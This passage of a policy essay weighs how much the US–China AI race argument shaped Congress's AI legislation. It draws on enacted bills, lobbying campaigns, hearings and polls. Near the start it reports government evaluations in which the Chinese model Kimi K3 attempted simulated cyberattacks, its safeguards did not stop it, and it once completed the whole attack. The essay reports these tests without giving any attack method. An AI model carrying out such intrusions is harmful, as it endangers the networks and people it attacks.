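The case for putting America's lead first is strongest when it concerns military power. Williams expects AI to transform warfare and help each country deter its adversaries. A lead can already make a difference in cyberattacks. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to CAISI. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. If those results were reversed, Chinese intelligence agencies would have the better tool for breaking into American networks.

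A Chinese lead could also spread the CCP's values, since people around the world would be using models that avoid subjects the party wants to suppress. The investor Andreessen went further, calling a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Their claims may still be right, but they should be checked because both men stood to gain from the policies they wanted.

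However, a lead doesn't protect Americans from the dangers that Tegmark and Matheny raised in 2023, uncontrollable AI and the theft of American models. Dangerous abilities also spread without theft. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model. In the government tests, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on the simulated network. A few months after American models gain such an ability, almost anyone may be able to download a model that has it. A lead gives the United States those months to repair its software, but they are valuable only if people use them.

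How the two dangers compare therefore depends on the rule. A requirement to guard a model's weights against theft protects the lead as well as the public, so the threat from China is a reason to adopt it. Laws on chatbots for children or on automated hiring prevent smaller harms than a Chinese military advantage would cause, but they would hardly affect which country has the advantage. A long halt to training is the hard case, because it might prevent the worst accident but might also give China the lead. *Regulate or Compete?* concludes that the American lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails even if they slow innovation. That seems right for a few months of testing, but the measurements since 2023 make it doubtful that the lead is large enough for a year's halt unless China stops too.

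## How much did the race argument decide what Congress did?

From 2023 to 2025, members of Congress kept warning that strict AI rules would help China, and Congress passed almost no strict AI rules. The warnings may not be the reason, because Congress also failed to pass most of the measures that members proposed for beating China, and the Senate rejected the proposal that would have freed AI companies from the most rules.

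### What Congress passed

Since 2017, members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and nearly half of those were parts of defence or spending laws. None gave an agency broad power to regulate AI.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts each AI provision of a long law separately. It found 147 provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, all but 36 of them in the annual defence acts. It reports that most provisions order studies, support research or direct officials to write further policies, and that very few place requirements on AI systems. One provision from 2023, for example, directed the Pentagon to design a trial of AI for planning aerial refuelling.

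The defence act of December 2025 added 37 AI sections, including two firm measures against China. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, although officials can grant exceptions for purposes such as research. It also lets the Treasury forbid Americans to invest in certain Chinese AI companies, and penalise those who do. Moolenaar said that American savings had for too long "been used to build up China's military and economy", Kharon reported.

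| Proposal | What happened by the end of 2025 | Was China the main stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No vote | Yes, for several senators who opposed it |
| Licensing | No vote | No, on either side |
| $32 billion a year for AI research | Congress did not provide it | One of the main reasons for it |
| Take It Down Act | Became law in May 2025 | No |
| State-law moratorium | The House passed it and the Senate removed it | One of two main reasons for it, with the burden of differing state laws |
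| Preemption in the defence bill | Republican leaders gave up in December 2025 | Yes, for Trump |
| GAIN AI Act, to serve American chip buyers first | The Senate passed it and negotiators dropped it | Yes |
| Hawley's bill to separate American AI from China | No vote | Yes |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Became law in December 2025 | Yes |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI | Became law in December 2025 | Yes |

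Members attach many kinds of measures to the annual defence bill, so a measure's inclusion does not by itself show that China was the reason for it. Lawfare notes that the latest one includes trials of AI for maintaining military vehicles.

### Counting references to China

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members mention China in AI hearings or AI bills. The closest figures cover legislation on all subjects. Zhang (2025), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, found that 564 of the roughly 12,600 measures introduced in the first seven months of 2025 referred to China, but fewer than half of those (247) had substantive provisions about it. Such a count also misses bills that are influenced by the rivalry but aren't about China. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite* describes these bills as increasingly common.

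In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six AI hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She picked out passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, and senators repeated them. The beliefs were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' AI promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

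This method can show that an idea was common, but not how common it was or whether it changed a vote. Counting mentions of China would be misleading. When Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation, he was using China as an example of bad rules, not as a rival that would win if America had rules.

Leach's second theme is another possible explanation for why there was no pause. In July 2023 Blumenthal again said he didn't expect one, this time comparing AI to a gold rush in which everybody was after the gold and few people enforced the law. Senators who thought a pause was impossible had a reason to reject it that didn't depend on China.

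### The case that the argument mattered

The law paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing AI as a race led directly to deregulation. It describes party leaders who present AI as a contest for national survival and "then pare back any restraint that might slow deployment". It quotes both Cruz and Schumer, but Schumer's line about innovation as a "north star" comes from a speech in which he also called for guardrails.

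Congress also had few restraints on AI to loosen. The main federal one was a requirement in Biden's executive order that developers of certain powerful models report to the government on their training and testing. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so it is very unlikely that he was reacting to R1's success.

Private remarks are better evidence of motive than speeches. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report that every background conversation with Biden's top aides "came back to China", whatever they said in public. But the aides were talking to journalists, so they still had an audience. They also worked for the White House that wrote the reporting requirement, which suggests that people can worry a great deal about China and still regulate AI.

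The race argument more plausibly affected what supporters of regulation felt they had to prove. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said in January 2026 that there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". If everyone accepts that goal, anyone who proposes a rule has to show that it won't slow the country down. Toner's promise in 2024 that her proposals would not impede innovation may be an example. This pressure could have weakened bills before anyone voted on them, which would leave little trace in the record.

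Members who shared the goal of winning the AI race with China used it to argue for very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Barr cited the race to support coal power, Guthrie to support waiving environmental rules for mineral refineries, and Meeks to support limits on chip sales. Barr represents Kentucky, a coal state, and would probably have supported coal without AI. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" other policies, which should be judged on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that members "just keep saying it" without a strategy.

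### Other explanations

The timing of several AI bills' failures fits the change in party control better than it fits concern about China. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee, under Cantwell, approved her bill to have the federal AI Safety Institute develop standards, and a bipartisan bill to set up a certification system for AI. Members had already been warning about China for over a year. Cantwell said the bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cruz then took over the committee, and by May 2025 he was comparing even government guidance on AI to something out of Orwell.

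Cruz cited China as a reason to avoid such rules, so the two explanations overlap for him. But he was already describing AI as a contest with China at a hearing in 2016, and between 2024 and 2025 his power over the committee's bills changed more than his belief in the race.

The change of administration explains less of what Congress did. It ended Biden's reporting requirement and gave opponents of regulation an ally in the White House, but Congress had passed no broad AI rules in 2023 or 2024 either. Democrats then held the Senate and the presidency, and Republicans held the House, so any such law needed support from both parties.

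Members also disagreed about what to regulate. A House task force of 24 members from both parties made 89 recommendations in December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, it preferred to regulate AI sector by sector and in small steps. That preference is a reason to oppose a licensing agency for all powerful models, regardless of competition with China.

The division of AI policy among committees also made agreement harder. According to the Federal Bar Association, more than two dozen committees can claim some part of it, so the chair of any one of them can advance only part of a general AI bill. There is less evidence of rivalry between committees, though Rounds said in 2023 that they would be less willing to work on bills that his group had claimed.

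These explanations may all be unnecessary, because most bills fail. When Congress enacts fewer than 30 out of hundreds of AI bills, the failure of a strict one doesn't need a special cause. The bills to fund research also failed, although they fitted the race argument and few people spoke against them.

### Spending and advertising

Companies and investors paid to spread the race argument. The earliest large campaign came from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 financial years. It took in another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it doesn't have to name.

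Between February and June 2024 the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The ads said that AI rules would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and one called such rules "pro-China legislation". Many asked people to write to Congress, without saying which bill to oppose. On 8 May 2025, the day of Cruz's hearing, Axios (2025) reported that the group was spending a seven-figure sum on a new television ad, which said that the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source" AI will define the future. Meta publishes open-weight models, so it had a commercial reason to promote that message.

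Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, gave Transformer a different reason. He said China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that losing this lead would endanger national security. He may well believe this, and Meta would benefit whether or not he does.

A much richer network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen's firm. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Fortune (2025) reported. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say that light regulation is crucial to the race with China and to the economy, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network funds candidates from both parties. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running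 for Congress who had sponsored his state's law on advanced AI. Gizmodo reported that the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, launched a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a single national AI policy.

Leading the Future could not have influenced what Congress did before it existed, including everything in 2023 and 2024 and the moratorium vote. It may have made members more cautious since it was founded, because a candidate who supports strict rules can now expect well-funded opposition. The Facebook campaign came early enough to have had an effect, but it was small, and nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

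### When the argument lost

The race argument does not appear to have decided what Congress did, because its users twice failed to block state AI laws in 2025. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Trump and a "powerful coalition of tech companies" could not get preemption into the defence bill, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors. Even with the president's support and a great deal of money behind it, the argument about China did not overcome Republicans' concern for the powers of the states.

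The GAIN AI Act, a more complicated case, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft, which buys such chips, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The White House adviser David Sacks also urged senators to drop it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration feared the bill would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China.

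Both sides could therefore say they were trying to beat China, one by keeping chips from it and the other by making the world depend on American technology, so the race argument could not settle which was right. The side with Nvidia and the White House won, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* credited the company's lobbying. That is plausible, but the president's opposition might have been enough on its own.

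The measures against China that did become law faced weaker opposition. DeepSeek has no base of voters in any congressional district, and the Pentagon can easily buy another chatbot. The investment limits cost American investors something, but Biden had already imposed similar limits by executive order, so Congress was partly confirming existing policy.

### Did voters want speed?

Members who put speed first were not following public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data protection rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* also reports that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other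 countries. Gallup ran the survey with the SCSP, Schmidt's think tank, which is unlikely to have tilted the questions towards caution because it has argued for years that the country must stay ahead. But the question about rules and speed did not mention China.

In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the US lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

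The most useful poll for judging the argument's effect comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, because it asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI.

| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI quickly | 19% | 33% |

The argument persuaded some people, but limits remained the more popular choice. The real effect may be smaller, because people who have just answered several questions about a threat can guess what the pollster has in mind. The project's summary also gives no date or sample size.

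The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78% of 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation when asked to pick between the two. The institute favours regulation, and few people will choose "no regulation" of anything powerful. The poll's question about state laws is closer to what Congress debated. Only 16% would have barred states from regulating AI, while half would have let them act until Congress passed federal rules.

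These majorities put little pressure on Congress, perhaps because few people voted on the issue. As late as April 2026, the pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety. Members could side with the companies or do nothing without much fear of losing their seats.

### What would count as evidence of cause?

It is hard to find a member who supported a binding rule, then dropped it and gave China as the reason, which would be the clearest evidence that the race argument decided what Congress did. Some House Republicans who had favoured federal rules backed the state-law moratorium in 2025, but Obernolte, their leader on AI, mainly cited the failure of privacy legislation. Greene and Blackburn turned against the moratorium over the powers of the states and the protection of children and musicians.

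Rounds comes closest to showing that the race argument decided a member's position. He gave China as his reason for opposing a pause on the day the 2023 letter made the news, and he said what would change his mind. But he had never supported a pause, so his statement doesn't show that the argument changed his position. If Beijing ever agreed to a pause that outsiders could verify and he still opposed one, that would show China was not his main reason.

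Records of negotiations would also help show how much the race argument mattered, especially a draft from which senators had cut a testing requirement, with a note saying the requirement would slow the US down against China. A sudden change in how close China seemed to the US in AI would help too. DeepSeek's R1 caused such a change, but it came out on the day Trump took office, so its effect on Congress is hard to separate from his.

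A slightly better test came in July 2026, when many people concluded from Moonshot's Kimi K3 that China had nearly caught up. Neither the president nor party control changed at the same time. By the autumn, more members were calling for guardrails or a slowdown than before, although support should have fallen if fear of losing the race were what kept members from backing restraint. They were responding to new warnings about losing control of AI, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the race argument either, but it suggests that fear of losing control of AI can outweigh fear of losing the race to China.
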